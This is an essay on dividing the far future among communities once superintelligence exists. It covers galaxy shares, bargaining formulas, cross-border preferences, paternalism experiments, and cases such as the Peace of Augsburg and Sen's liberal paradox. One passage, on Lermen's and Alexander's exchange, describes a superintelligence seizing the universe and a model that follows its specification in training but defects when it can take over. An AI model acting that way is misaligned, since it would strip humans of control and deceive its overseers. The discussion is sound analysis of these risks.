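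Permanent shares could also do damage before anyone receives them. If people believe they will keep whatever they hold when superintelligence arrives, they have a reason to grab as much as they can first, and to fight any safety measure that might delay their share. The supplement similarly warns that if people expect bargaining power to decide the division, they will spend the crucial years competing for position when they should be cooperating to reduce risk. The critic thinks that letting people buy galaxies with their existing wealth encourages the same behaviour, and that a reward for altruists would do little to prevent it, since people could easily learn to look altruistic.

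One of the critic's remedies is to give everyone a share they can't sell, lease or borrow against. Many countries already ban the sale of organs, and nobody may sell themselves into slavery. After the fall of the Soviet Union, the Russian government gave ordinary people vouchers that they could sell or exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy.

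The other remedy is to leave most of the universe unallocated. People would divide everything within the first 1,000 light-years now, and some future competition or civic process would assign each further 1,000-light-year shell. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so nearly everything would stay open, and later generations could correct mistakes in the early rounds. A commenter noticed that people could win extra shares by cloning themselves. The critic would count all the clones as one party, but somebody could still gain shares by having many children.

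Some readers of the scenario doubt that the rich would end up with the tickets. One argues that there isn't enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority, and that many people would want to keep their part of the universe, for example so that new forms of life there could worship them. But if many people want to sell and buyers have little to offer, the price falls, and people who care only mildly about distant galaxies may still accept it. The Russian vouchers suggest this can happen quickly. People with superintelligent advisers might get better terms than the Russians did, but those who prefer a house by the sea to a galaxy would still sell.

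That person's case is also the best argument against banning sales, because the gains in *Stratified Utopia* come from this kind of exchange. The critic replies that nearly everyone would eventually find some use for their share, even if they only mined it and sent the output home. This may be true, but a trade would still leave the owner better off. Making only part of each share unsellable would protect everybody's chance of a very long life and still allow most of the useful trades.

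Another reader thinks the critic doesn't go far enough. This reader argues that property is power, and that people who have much more than others will use it to take what the rest still have, by force or by paying for laws that favor them. A ban on selling galaxies wouldn't help if the richest people could buy its repeal. The critic agrees that this could happen, but argues that a permanent underclass would be bad even if its property stayed safe.

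Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* defends the scenario more generally. In it, Scott Alexander recalls that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, described it as a minimum: people should ask whether a politician's vision of the future is at least as good, and demand something better if it isn't. By that standard, the critic is doing what the scenario invites people to do. But the critic worries that policymakers, who read documents like this one, will remember that a permanent underclass is acceptable and forget that everyone in it was supposed to be rich.

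### Would property survive superintelligence?

The argument about selling galaxies assumes that people will own them. Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* disputes the popular idea that shares in AI companies will one day buy moons and galaxies. Lermen writes that property rights are entries in government databases and last only while someone with enough force enforces them. The Aztecs were very rich, but the Spanish were stronger and took their gold. A superintelligence would be stronger than any state, so it could keep the universe for itself. Even if it formally respected property rights, it could find a legally binding way to get people to sign theirs away.

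Lermen considers two more hopeful cases. If there were many AIs, they might agree to respect each other's property to avoid the losses of war, but humans wouldn't be part of that agreement. And an AI that truly cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve the arbitrary distribution of wealth it inherited, so the people now racing to build AI could end up with nothing.

Alexander replied to Lermen that he defends the survival of property only as one of many possible scenarios. He agrees that nobody gets anything if the AI's goals conflict with its makers' intentions. But companies already train their models to follow a written specification, and he thinks a superintelligence might follow one too. The specification would probably require the AI to serve its users, obey national law and defer to some kind of board. A chief executive who wanted to become dictator would have to get a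 different specification past the company's alignment researchers, its shareholders and the government. Alexander compares him to a hospital director who wants the staff to poison the 1% of patients he dislikes. The people in charge would mostly be rich and attached to the existing order, and nobody would have time to organise a revolution, so money might keep its value.

Lermen answers that companies wrote these specifications for chatbots. A model may learn to follow one in training but not follow it when it has a chance to take over. OpenAI's specification also bars its models from acting as enforcers of laws or morality, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that they will defend everybody's property. Alexander's reply does show that property could survive, but only if someone works out how to make a superintelligence do what its makers intend. Every scheme for having an AI divide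 the future depends on this too, including those that ignore existing wealth.

Property needn't depend on the law, however. A commenter replying to Lermen described a small group that builds a superintelligence that obeys them, but disagrees about what to do with the universe. They divide it like a pizza, with Earth at the centre, and build the next generation of AIs to obey each owner inside their own slice, prevent attacks on the others and allow no torture simulations anywhere. These AIs respect the borders because doing so is one of their goals. The commenter gave a story like this a low probability, though more than 1%.

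Yampolskiy's and Roko's schemes could also work by writing everyone's share into the AI's aims, so they are less exposed to Lermen's objection than a plan that relies on company stock. But whoever writes those aims also decides who gets a share. Lermen expects very few people to have this power, perhaps only one, since any of them could quickly use the AI to get rid of the others. The commenter thinks they might divide the universe according to existing shareholdings, because these are an obvious rule to agree on and a company's board may feel answerable to its shareholders. They might just as easily split it equally among themselves. A small investor in an AI company would then depend on their goodwill as much as someone who had never owned stock.

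## When does division give everyone nearly all they want?

If everyone gets a share of the future and a superintelligence reliably protects each share, how happy people are with the result depends on what they want. Sometimes two communities can both get almost everything they want, even though each would have liked to own the whole universe.

### Two communities with different tastes

*Stratified Utopia* gives formulas for its two parties with opposite tastes. Call them M, which has mundane values, and E, which has exotic ones. Let x be the share of nearby resources that goes to E, and y the share of distant resources that goes to E. M gets the rest of both. Their scores are:

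M: 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

E: x + 100y

All the nearby resources are worth 100 to community M and 1 to community E, while all the distant ones are worth 1 to M and 100 to E. If they split both kinds evenly, each community scores 50 + 0.5, or 50.5. If M takes everything nearby and E takes everything distant, each scores 100. If M takes everything distant and E takes everything nearby, each scores 1.

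Other deals besides specialising also beat an even split. If M got everything nearby plus a third of the distant resources, M would be slightly happier than under specialising, and E would still score about 67. Economists have several rules for predicting or recommending a deal between two parties. The best known is the Nash bargaining solution, which is the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point, here the even split. Multiplying the gains favours balanced deals, since gains of 50 and 50 give 2,500 but gains of 90 and 10 give 900.

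This rule picks full specialisation because no deal gives a larger product of gains. The two scores add up to 101 − 99x + 99y, which is highest when x is 0 and y is 1, where it reaches 200. The even split gives a total of 101, so the two gains can't add up to more than 99. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so the product can't exceed 49.5 × 49.5, which is what specialisation gives. Nardo points out that the same deal is picked by another standard rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to gain.

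Both communities can gain from specialising even if one is much more powerful. Suppose that without a deal E would get only 10% of everything, so that M would score 90.9 and E would score 10.1. Specialising would still raise both scores. M could demand some distant galaxies too, but every 1% of them adds only 0.01 to M's score and takes 1 from E's. Under the Nash rule, E gets all the distant resources if it would have at least about 2% of everything without a deal. If it would have 1%, it still gets about half of them. A real M might bargain for more, though it barely wants the distant resources.

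### The Milky Way for one group, everything else for another

Forethought describes a case in which most people have fairly ordinary values and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible total of well-being. The majority turns the Milky Way into a utopia by ordinary standards, and the utilitarians take all the other reachable galaxies. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, estimates that we could affect 20 billion galaxies, so the utilitarians give up only one 20-billionth of what they could have had.

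Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, make a similar argument about digital minds that could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. If these minds get 99.99% of everything and humans get 0.01%, a total utilitarian loses almost nothing. Humans might still find the result at least 90% as good as owning everything, because the digital minds would make the world so much richer that 0.01% of it would be an enormous fortune.

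These percentages can hide how much somebody is giving up. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, criticises an earlier version of the Milky Way example by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, an AI converts nearly the whole reachable universe into hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, but leaves the Milky Way for us. Bostrom thinks someone could choose this over converting everything and still place great weight on morality. Haggstrom replies that the choice only affects the Milky Way, so the other galaxies are irrelevant. The Milky Way might support 10²⁴ thriving beings if left to us, but 10⁴⁵ even happier ones if converted to hedonium. He compares Bostrom's reasoning to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive, although he admits that he would also prefer to keep the Milky Way for us.

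This is a good objection to a utilitarian giving a galaxy away when she already controls everything, but it is much weaker when she has to negotiate. If all galaxies are equally valuable to her, she should give up one to avoid any risk greater than one in 20 billion of losing them all, and any war or race for power carries a far greater risk than that.

### What has to be true for this to work

The communities have to want different things, so that they have something to trade. Forethought expects some to want rocky planets to live on and others to want to preserve the most beautiful parts of the cosmos. It also expects some to want resources soon while others don't mind waiting, and some to be more willing to gamble on a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled.

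If M and E both valued nearby resources 100 times as much as distant ones, their scores would add up to 101 however they divided the resources, so neither could gain without the other losing. People with similar values can therefore be harder to satisfy together than people with very different ones. Annie and Bob, who worship different deities, may want the same places for their temples. Either could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

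It also helps if at least one side's wants are easy to satisfy. The Milky Way deal works because people with ordinary values don't have much use for a second galaxy. Drexler (2024), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, argues that growth can make people less greedy for a similar reason. He assumes that every doubling of what you have is worth the same to you. Suppose two sides each hold half of today's resources, and the total will grow 1,000-fold. If they keep equal shares, each will double its holdings about ten times. Taking 90% instead would add less than one more doubling. If a failed grab would leave a side with only what it has today, the grab isn't worth trying when the chance of failure exceeds about 8%. If the total grew by only 50%, the grab would be worth trying even with a 55% chance of failure.

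Drexler admits that the argument requires people to decide before the growth happens and to treat it as one big step. Once they are rich, the next doubling is worth as much as the last one, and they may start fighting over it. Forethought has a related worry that when people have all the food, comfort and safety they can use, they will spend the rest of their wealth on whatever they can never have enough of, which might be well-being for others, shrines to themselves or a collection of galaxies. Somebody who wants as many galaxies as possible finds 90% of them 1.8 times as good as 50%, however many there are. So a deal made now, while most people's wants are still modest, might satisfy more people than one made after everyone is extremely rich.

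The formulas for M and E also assume that each community cares only about what it does with its own resources. Someone who wants to be richer than everybody else doesn't fit this assumption, because they are worse off when other people are wealthier. Drexler thinks growth would help a little, because everyone could live well even with large gaps in wealth. He is less hopeful about people who want power over others.

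Division can also miss large gains when people care about what happens in other domains. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the example of a million people who each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with flourishing civilisations. Each person values their own simulations 1,000 times as much as the same amount of flourishing civilisation. They value civilisations in anyone's galaxy, but don't care about other people's simulations. If everyone simulates themselves, each person scores 1. If everyone builds civilisations, each person scores 1,000, because they get a million galaxies' worth of something they value a thousandth as much. Letting all the owners do what they like best with their own galaxies therefore gives them a thousandth of what they could have had. This is difficult to fix because each owner would most like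 to simulate themselves while everyone else builds civilisations.

### When one community hates what the other does

Now suppose that E wants to fill its galaxies with wilderness, as the deep ecologists would, and M is horrified by the animal suffering there. Nardo's formulas leave out such cross-border preferences. The extension below is not Nardo's, but it needs only one more term. Let k be how much M would lose if E used all the distant resources. M's score becomes:

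M: 100(1 − x) + (1 − y) − ky

E's formula stays the same, so E still scores 100 from specialisation and 50.5 from an even split. M now scores 100 − k from specialisation and 50.5 − k/2 from an even split:

| k | M's score if it takes everything nearby and E takes everything distant | M's score from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 25.5 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 |
| 150 | −50 | −24.5 |

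M prefers specialisation only while k is below 99. When k is above 99, M would rather give up half of the nearby resources, which it values highly, to keep half of the distant ones away from E.

M and E could also make a deal in between. When k is 99, M could take everything nearby and a quarter of the distant galaxies. M would then score 26 and E 75, so both would do better than with an even split. But M would get almost nothing from using those distant galaxies, and would want them mainly so that E couldn't have them.

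So some division can still be better than an even split, even when it gives M much less than everything it wants. When k is only 30, M scores 70 from specialisation, compared with 101 if it owned everything. If k is above 101, M would prefer an empty universe to an even split.

### Why more resources don't help

Abundance makes it easier for people to get enough for themselves, but it also lets them do more of what their neighbours hate. Suppose k is 30 and M scores 70 from specialisation. If E finds twice as many galaxies and fills them all with wilderness, M's loss doubles to 60 and its score falls to 40. With four times the original number, M's score falls to −20, while E's rises from 100 to 400. M gains nothing to offset its loss, because it already had everything it wanted near Earth.

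Giving M half of the new galaxies would slow the growth of M's loss but not stop it, because E's half would still grow. M's loss would stop growing only if M didn't care about the amount of what it objects to. Someone who finds one planet of suffering animals as bad as a billion such planets loses nothing more when E expands. But they were already unhappy about the first planet, and extra galaxies of their own won't change that.

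MacAskill gives a more extreme example about how to judge the future as a whole. Suppose that goods and bads each matter less and less as they pile up, and that you count them separately, so that more good can't cancel out the bad. Suppose also that a wonderful society around a single star would achieve half of all possible good, and that an equal amount of bad would be just as bad. If people settle all 10²² stars we could reach, they will get very close to the maximum amount of good. But if even one part in 10²² of what they do is bad, that adds up to a whole star system of bad, enough to bring the future below half of its possible value. With only a million stars, it would take one part in a million to lose that much, so the share that can go wrong shrinks as the number of stars grows.

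Perhaps few people hold exactly this view, and MacAskill thinks that every way of putting a limit on value has problems. But many people believe that a happy planet doesn't make up for a planet of torture, so for them a larger universe mostly means more places where something terrible could happen.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* suggests that any policy meant to satisfy everyone should include measures against creating extremely miserable digital minds, because people can thrive without creating such minds. E gives up little under such a ban if the misery is only a side effect of something it wants, but a great deal if M hates the very thing E wants the galaxies for.

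### Ideals that are worse than nothing to each other

Division does worst when each community would rather see an empty universe than the other's utopia. One reader objected to *Stratified Utopia* on these grounds, seeing no possible compromise between someone who thinks nature is a hellish pit of suffering and someone who thinks living in a world run entirely by AI is a kind of torture.

Nardo replied that people this worried about suffering in nature usually care about how much of it there is, so distant resources would matter far more to them than Earth. They could perhaps leave Earth wild in return for control of the other galaxies. This works if the nature lover only wants Earth, but not if she wants forests around every suitable star, because then both sides want the same galaxies. Nardo also admitted having no good answer for someone who only cares about preventing suffering on Earth.

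Division can leave both sides with an outcome they consider worse than an empty universe. Suppose each side scores 1 if its own ideal fills the universe, −2 if the other side's ideal does, and 0 if the universe is empty. If each gets half, both score 0.5 − 1, or −0.5. Tossing a coin and giving the winner everything would produce the same score on average, though division does spare them a war and the risk of total defeat.

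Tomasik argues that two sides can usually gain from compromise unless their values are complete opposites. Here, each side scores the other's ideal at −2, so it loses more from the other's half than it gains from its own. Both would be better off if they each agreed to build less of their utopia, or to leave out the parts that the other side can't bear. If each scored the other's ideal at −1, one side's gain would always equal the other's loss, and they would have nothing to negotiate.

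## Which preferences cross a border, and how common are they?

The animal welfarists want the ecologists' animals to stop suffering, Annie may want Bob to worship her deity, and a bully may want his old enemies to be miserable wherever they live. These are all cross-border preferences. Whoever divides the future could move the domains further apart, give everyone more resources, or let one side pay the other to change. A remedy that satisfies one of these people can be useless to another, because they mind different things.

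### What would satisfy them?

The welfarists care how the animals feel. Distance doesn't change that, and abundance can make the problem worse by adding more wild planets. A trade could work well, because every animal that stops suffering is a gain for them. They could offer the ecologists extra galaxies in return for wildlife that can't feel pain, and would then have no objection to lions eating gazelles. The ecologists might think painless gazelles spoil the wilderness, but the two sides could at least negotiate.

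People also disapprove of things that make nobody miserable. Someone who thinks it is wrong to sell a kidney may object even if the buyer and the seller are both delighted, so making the seller happier won't remove the objection. Abundance might make such sales rarer, because rich people rarely need to sell their organs and doctors may learn to grow new ones. But it won't stop people from doing things they enjoy, such as fighting duels. Paying duellists to stop might work, although someone who thinks duelling is wicked may hate the idea of rewarding them. With enough distance, the objector would hear about fewer duels and probably worry less, but it wouldn't stop the duels.

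Other people care about one particular place, such as the Temple Mount. A superintelligence could build an exact copy of the hill in each community's domain, but many believers want their temple or mosque on the original spot, and they may find it insulting to be offered a galaxy in exchange. The alternative to dividing such a place is to agree on rules for sharing it. After Israel captured the site in 1967, it left a Muslim trust in charge and let Jews visit but not pray there. This protected the mosque, but people who wanted a new Temple could only visit. Few places are this contested, but Earth may be one of them. If most people want to live on the planet where humans evolved, access to distant galaxies won't make it less crowded.

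Someone who wants to be the richest person alive gains nothing from abundance if everybody else gets richer too, and a payment that moves him up the ranking moves somebody else down. Separating people helps more, because they mostly compare themselves with those they know about. Each community could have its own richest person and most admired poet. Roko expects most people to create companions who rank below them, but he also describes being stuck in a hierarchy with someone else at the top as a kind of harm, even for people who consent to it. Satisfying the creator's wish for status would then harm the companions.

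The bully is harder to satisfy because he won't accept simulated victims. He wants his real enemies to suffer, so moving them further away doesn't help, and abundance could give him more ways to hurt them. Compensating him for leaving them alone would reward him for wanting to hurt them, which gives people like him a bargaining advantage.

Someone can also want others to suffer without enjoying their suffering. In a reply to Roko, Thomas Cederborg imagines Bob, who would prefer a world with no heretics and no suffering but believes that an ethical AI must punish any heretics who exist. If his neighbour Steve, a heretic, sincerely repented, this Bob might be satisfied, but the bully would still want Steve to suffer.

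If Annie wants her deity to have as many worshippers as possible, abundance helps, because she can fill her domain with them. If she wants everybody to worship it, neither distance nor abundance helps. She could pay unbelievers to attend services, but she probably wants sincere faith, and people can't change their beliefs for money. If she fears that unbelievers will go to hell, she is worried about their welfare, and good evidence that there is no hell would end that worry, but it wouldn't change her mind if she thinks her deity deserves everyone's worship.

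### Do people interfere when they have nothing to gain?

Roko grants that some people have preferences about the whole universe, but thinks the real world shows that these are "a smaller thing" than the wish to have a volcano lair to yourself. Economists have tested how often people interfere with strangers whose choices don't affect them.

In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2020), Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels had 303 people in Cologne decide which payments a later participant could choose from. One menu had three options: €15 in six months; €2 today and €12 in six months; or €4 today and €2 in six months. The deciders could remove any options as long as they left at least one. Their decisions didn't affect their own pay, and they could send advice instead of removing anything. They still removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time. About 38% of them never removed anything.

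Most deciders who interfered were trying to help. They were stricter with participants who said they were unhappy about being impatient than with those who were content with it. But they also imposed their own ideals, since deciders who were more patient with their own money demanded more patience from strangers. They wrongly expected strangers to choose much as they would, so the most patient deciders often didn't realise how many people their restrictions would affect.

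Ambuehl and colleagues also asked these participants and 100 others, all living in Germany, about taxes in Switzerland. About 84% supported higher Swiss tobacco taxes, 72% supported a new tax on sugary drinks, and 54% supported higher alcohol taxes. Smokers were less keen on the tobacco tax, even though they wouldn't have to pay it. These preferences literally cross a border, but participants gave up nothing by expressing them in a survey.

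People interfere much less if they can only do so by taking away a choice. Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), in *Free to Fail?*, ran two experiments with more than 14,000 Americans. Each participant learned about a stranger who was about to pick a gamble over a safe $4 only because of a mistake about the odds. When participants could tell the stranger the true odds, about 85% did so. When they could only take away the choice and hand over the $4, about a third did. Bartling and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of people care about a stranger's welfare but not the stranger's freedom to choose, and disagree with the stranger about what that welfare is. This group is the most worrying for a scheme of division, because they might object to another domain even if everyone living there has exactly what they want.

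Disapproval of consensual trades is also common. In *Inequality as a Constraint on (Repugnant) Markets*, Hild and Schmidhäuser (2026) asked 1,073 people in the United States and nine European countries whether society should prevent certain trades, including kidney sales, prostitution, paid surrogacy and loans from loan sharks. Between 21% and 54% said yes, depending on the trade and on how much each side earned. Only 5% to 7% wanted to prevent someone from selling a coin collection.

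When the buyer and seller both earned about $101,000 a year, an average of 35% wanted to prevent the controversial trades. This rose to 39% when both earned about $33,000, and to 43% when the buyer had the higher income and the seller the lower one. Making everyone richer might therefore reduce this disapproval a little, but narrowing the gaps between people as well would probably help more. Letting a few people buy most of the galaxies could lead more people to object to what happens in them.

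It also matters whether people can say no. In a laboratory experiment reported in Erkut and Kübler's *Repugnant transactions* (2026), one person could pay another to take over an unpleasant task, either waiting around or listening to a painful tone. Only some of those who received the offer could refuse it. Onlookers were most likely to ban the trade when it involved the painful tone and the other person couldn't refuse, with up to 80% banning it in that case, according to Erkut and Kübler's 2021 abstract.

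In *Double standards* (2026), Erkut and Kübler found that the onlookers judged the trade much as the person facing the tone did, while the person making the offer was more willing to allow it. They also found that a real right to refuse reduced opposition among all of them and largely removed the differences. If this carries over to whole communities, outsiders may object most to domains whose inhabitants can't leave, and their rulers may not understand why.

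### How much would people pay to interfere?

Ambuehl and colleagues left open how much of their own money people would give up to restrict others, a question that later experiments have partly answered. In *Estimating the Distaste for Price Gouging with Incentivized Consumer Reports*, Holz, Jiménez-Durán and Laguna-Müggenburg (2024) let people pay to report sellers who had raised the price of protective equipment during an emergency. Over 75% paid, even if other people were willing to buy at those prices. Many American states ban such price increases, so some people may have paid because they wanted others to obey the law.

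*Why High Incentives Cause Repugnance* (Stüber 2024) measured what people would pay to permit or prohibit a stranger being offered either €10 or €500 to register as a stem-cell donor. Most people (63%) didn't respond to the amount and 20% were more favourable when it was higher, but 17% prohibited the high payment because they wanted to protect people whom the money would persuade. Members of ethics committees were much less supportive of high payments than the public was, so a committee of experts might set a stricter floor than most people would want.

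People will even pay to destroy the earnings of strangers who have done them no harm. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) recruited people to count small pictures for a bonus of £1. Some of them could get the answers from an AI model. A second group of 491 people in the UK each received 40p and could spend it on destroying those bonuses, though they gained nothing by doing so. Each penny spent destroyed 5p of a bonus. On average, they destroyed 36% of the bonus of someone who had used the AI for every task, which cost them about 7p. Some people destroy money in similar games for no obvious reason, so the AI use may not explain all of this, but the second group destroyed more of a person's bonus the more often that person had used the AI.

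These are small amounts, and most people spend far more on their own homes than on changing how foreigners live, which supports Roko's view. Division can also remain preferable when cross-border preferences are fairly strong. In the example of M and E, M still preferred specialisation until it disliked E's wilderness almost as much as it valued everything near Earth.

But preferences that are minor now may become more important when people are rich. Suppose a woman cares 50 times as much about having a good home as about stopping duels in other domains. While her resources are limited, she spends them on the home. Once she has the best home she can imagine, stopping duels may be the best use of what she has left. Cederborg similarly argues, in reply to Roko, that people who need little for themselves could spend nearly everything else on hurting or controlling others without giving up anything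 they care about.

Roko's claim that most people don't mind what strangers do is plausible, but a minority who care intensely could still cause a lot of trouble. He seems to agree, since he blames "a few people with a lot of leverage" for trying to influence every video game. A scheme for dividing the future has to cope with this minority too.

### Religion in Germany after 1555

In the Peace of Augsburg (1555), the rulers of the Holy Roman Empire tried to settle decades of conflict between Catholics and Lutherans by letting each prince choose one of the two faiths for his lands. Subjects who objected could sell their property, pay a tax and emigrate.

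Many people on both sides still thought that their neighbours' faith led to damnation. Yet the peace mostly held for about sixty years, because neither side was willing to bear what it would take to convert the other by force. So even a strong wish for everyone to share one faith doesn't always prevent division, at least when the alternative is a war that nobody expects to win.

The settlement didn't cover Calvinists, although several princes later adopted their faith. It required any Catholic bishop who ruled a territory to give it up if he became a Protestant. In 1582, the archbishop of Cologne converted and tried to keep his lands. He was one of the seven electors who chose the emperor, and three of the others were already Protestant, so his conversion threatened to give Protestants a majority. Bavarian and Spanish troops helped drive him out. A change of faith in one domain could have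 changed who ruled the whole Empire, so the Catholics had more at stake than their feelings about how people worshipped in Cologne.

The Thirty Years' War began in 1618 and killed millions of people. Religion was only one of its causes, so the war doesn't prove that division by faith was bound to fail. The treaties that ended it in 1648 kept the division but added Calvinism to the permitted faiths. In most of the Empire, they also raised the minimum protection for religious minorities by letting them go on worshipping wherever they had been free to do so in 1624.

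### Slavery in the United States before 1861

Before the Civil War, each American state decided for itself whether to allow slavery. Many Northerners disliked slavery but were willing to leave it alone in the South. In the 1844 presidential election, the antislavery Liberty Party won only about 2% of the vote.

Slavery was hard to keep on one side of the border because enslaved people escaped across it. The Constitution required free states to return them, and an 1850 law forced ordinary Northerners to take part. Federal officials could order bystanders to help catch a fugitive, and anyone who hid one risked six months in prison. The accused had no right to a jury or even to testify. Enforcing the law also made slavery hard to ignore for Northerners who had managed not to think about it. In 1854, soldiers marched a fugitive named Anthony Burns through Boston, past a crowd of tens of thousands,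 to a ship that took him back to slavery in Virginia.

Slaveholders had cross-border preferences too. When South Carolina left the Union in December 1860, it complained that Northern states refused to return escaped slaves and had denounced slavery as sinful. It apparently wanted Northerners to stop condemning slavery, as well as to leave it alone in the South.

In 1860 the Republicans promised to leave slavery alone in the states that already had it, but they wanted to keep it out of the western territories. Both sides cared about what would happen on land where most of them would never live, so each new territory made the dispute over slavery worse.

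The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison wanted the North to leave the Union so that it would stop helping slaveholders. That could have satisfied someone who mainly objected to taking part in slavery. But a new border would not by itself have freed any of the nearly four million people enslaved by 1860, so someone who cared about them could not have been content with it unless they shared Garrison's hope that slavery would collapse without Northern support.

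The American arrangement also lacked the exit right that most schemes of division include. A border authority that enforced one would have protected Burns instead of sending him back, and slavery could hardly have lasted if everyone had been free to leave. So the American case shows how strongly outsiders may object when people can't leave, but not that division fails when they can. The animals on the ecologists' planet can't leave either.

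### Would extrapolated wishes be milder?

An AI that followed people's extrapolated volitions would have to work out what these Germans and Americans would have wanted if they had known more and thought longer. We can't tell that from their history. Catholics and Lutherans in Germany now live peacefully on the same streets, but this doesn't show that reflection makes people more tolerant, because many of them are less religious than their ancestors or grew up with friends of the other faith. A Lutheran of 1555 would have had less reason to worry about Catholics if he had learned that there was no hell, but he might have tried even harder to convert them if he had become certain that there was one.

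In the United States, opposition to slavery grew as people learned more about it from those who had escaped, such as Frederick Douglass, and from the novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin*. Greater knowledge seems to have strengthened this cross-border preference. Fuller understanding might also have ended the conflict by making slaveholders want to stop. But some slaveholders had read the abolitionists' arguments and written long replies, so it would be risky to assume that all of them would have changed their minds.

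The experiments suggest that some objections would weaken. People leave better-informed choosers more freedom, according to *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), and extrapolated volitions are as well informed as anyone could make them. Some disapproval may also rest on a mistake about what other people think. Averaged over all the trades, including the coin sale, Hild and Schmidhäuser found that participants expected 44% of others to want to prevent a trade, but only 33% did.

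Other objections might survive extrapolation. When Ambuehl and colleagues told people what strangers actually chose, they still imposed their own ideals just as much. Someone who objects because a being is suffering, rather than because it might be making a mistake, could easily object more after learning more. If the welfarists learned that insects suffer as intensely as gazelles do, they would have far more to object to on the ecologists' planets. Extrapolation may therefore make people more relaxed about what informed adults do with each other, but less willing to ignore what happens to animals, children and others who never agreed to live where they do.

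## Does a right to rule one's own domain conflict with what everyone prefers?

When communities dislike each other's practices, letting each one rule its own domain can lead to an outcome that they all like less than another they could have had. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that even very small rights can cause this problem.

### Prude, Lewd and one copy of a book

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, begins with the common complaint that majority voting is illiberal. If you want pink walls in your bedroom, most people would say you should have them, even if all your neighbours prefer white.

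Sen proved that no rule for ranking society's possible outcomes from everybody's preferences can meet four conditions at once. The first, unrestricted domain, requires the rule to work whatever people prefer ("domain" here means the range of possible preferences, not territory). The second, the Pareto condition, requires the rule to rank one outcome above another if everybody prefers it. The third, minimal liberty, requires that at least two people each get to settle the ranking of at least one pair of outcomes. For example, you might settle the ranking of two worlds that differ only in the colour of your bedroom. The fourth requires the rule to produce a winner, meaning an outcome that no other outcome beats.

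His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that was banned in several countries for its sex scenes. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would enjoy the book, but would enjoy the thought of Prude reading it even more. From best to worst, they rank the outcomes like this:

Prude: nobody reads it, Prude reads it, Lewd reads it

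Lewd: Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, nobody reads it

If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, only Prude's own reading is at stake, so he should decide. He prefers that nobody reads it, so "nobody" beats "Prude". Likewise, Lewd should decide between reading it himself and nobody reading it, and he would rather read it, so "Lewd" beats "nobody". But both of them would rather have Prude read it than Lewd, so by the Pareto condition "Prude" beats "Lewd". These rankings form a cycle, so whichever outcome society picks, another one beats it.

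Giving people more rights wouldn't remove the conflict, because the proof uses only one pair of outcomes for each person. According to the science blog Mapping Ignorance, some people hoped to escape the conflict by allowing for differences in how people understand and describe the same events. The philosopher Hun Chung proved that the conflict can arise even then.

Sen concluded that society shouldn't always follow unanimous preferences, although he saw something very central in the idea of respecting them. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) explains that the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell found a similar conflict but drew the opposite conclusion. They would judge laws only by how well off people are, because any independent principle of fairness, including a liberal right, will sometimes make everybody worse off.

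### Duels and bullfights

Prude and Lewd have to share a book, but communities with their own domains can each keep their own customs. Suppose one community holds duels, another holds bullfights, and each is disgusted by what the other does. Each gains 10 from its own custom and loses 15 from the other's:

| | Duelling community | Bullfighting community |
|---|---|---|
| Both customs continue | −5 | −5 |
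| Only duels continue | 10 | −15 |
| Only bullfights continue | −15 | 10 |
| Both customs stop | 0 | 0 |

If there are no bullfights, the duellists get to decide whether to keep duelling, and they would, so "only duels" beats "both stop". If there are duels, the bullfighters get to decide whether to keep holding bullfights, and they would, so "both continue" beats "only duels". But everyone prefers "both stop" to "both continue", which completes the same kind of cycle.

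In this prisoner's dilemma, both customs would continue, because each community does better by keeping its own, whatever the other does.

The cycle arises because each community minds the other's custom more than it values its own. If the bullfighters lost only 5 from the duels, they would score 5 when both customs continue and would no longer want both to stop. The duellists would still be unhappy, but self-rule would no longer override a unanimous preference.

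With more communities, much milder dislikes can have the same effect. Suppose 1,001 communities each gain 10 from a custom of their own and lose 0.02 from each of the others' customs. If they all carry on, each loses 20 in total and ends up at −10, so they would all prefer that everybody stopped. Yet none of them would gain by stopping alone. If one community consisted of hermits who didn't care what anyone else did, the preference would no longer be unanimous, since the hermits would lose 10 by stopping. But the other thousand could stop while the hermits carried on, which would be much better for the thousand and no worse for the hermits. This assumes that small dislikes add up, which may be wrong, because few people have a separate feeling about each of a thousand foreign customs.

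### Do rights come before the ranking?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argues that the contradiction comes from treating a right as a say in how society ranks outcomes. He thinks rights instead limit which outcomes are open to society in the first place. If he has a right to live in New York or Massachusetts and chooses Massachusetts, he rules out every outcome in which he lives in New York, and society can rank only the rest. If society has already ranked every outcome, it must take the highest one that nobody has ruled out by using their rights.

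On this view, Prude refuses the book, which rules out "Prude", and Lewd takes it, which rules out "nobody". Only "Lewd" is left, so society has nothing to rank and there is no cycle. But both people still prefer "Prude" to "Lewd". Nozick removes the contradiction by letting rights override the Pareto condition. The same reply would leave the duellists and bullfighters at −5 each.

Nozick takes Sen's theorem as further evidence that no one can keep a society in any preferred pattern without continual interference, so the conflict would not trouble him. If society ranked the outcomes first and people then used their rights, their choices could turn the top-ranked outcome into a different one, and someone would have to keep interfering to stop them. Ungureanu argues that Nozick's answer to Sen is inconsistent with his own theory of natural rights, but that a consistent answer is possible if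 the framework includes more information than Sen's does.

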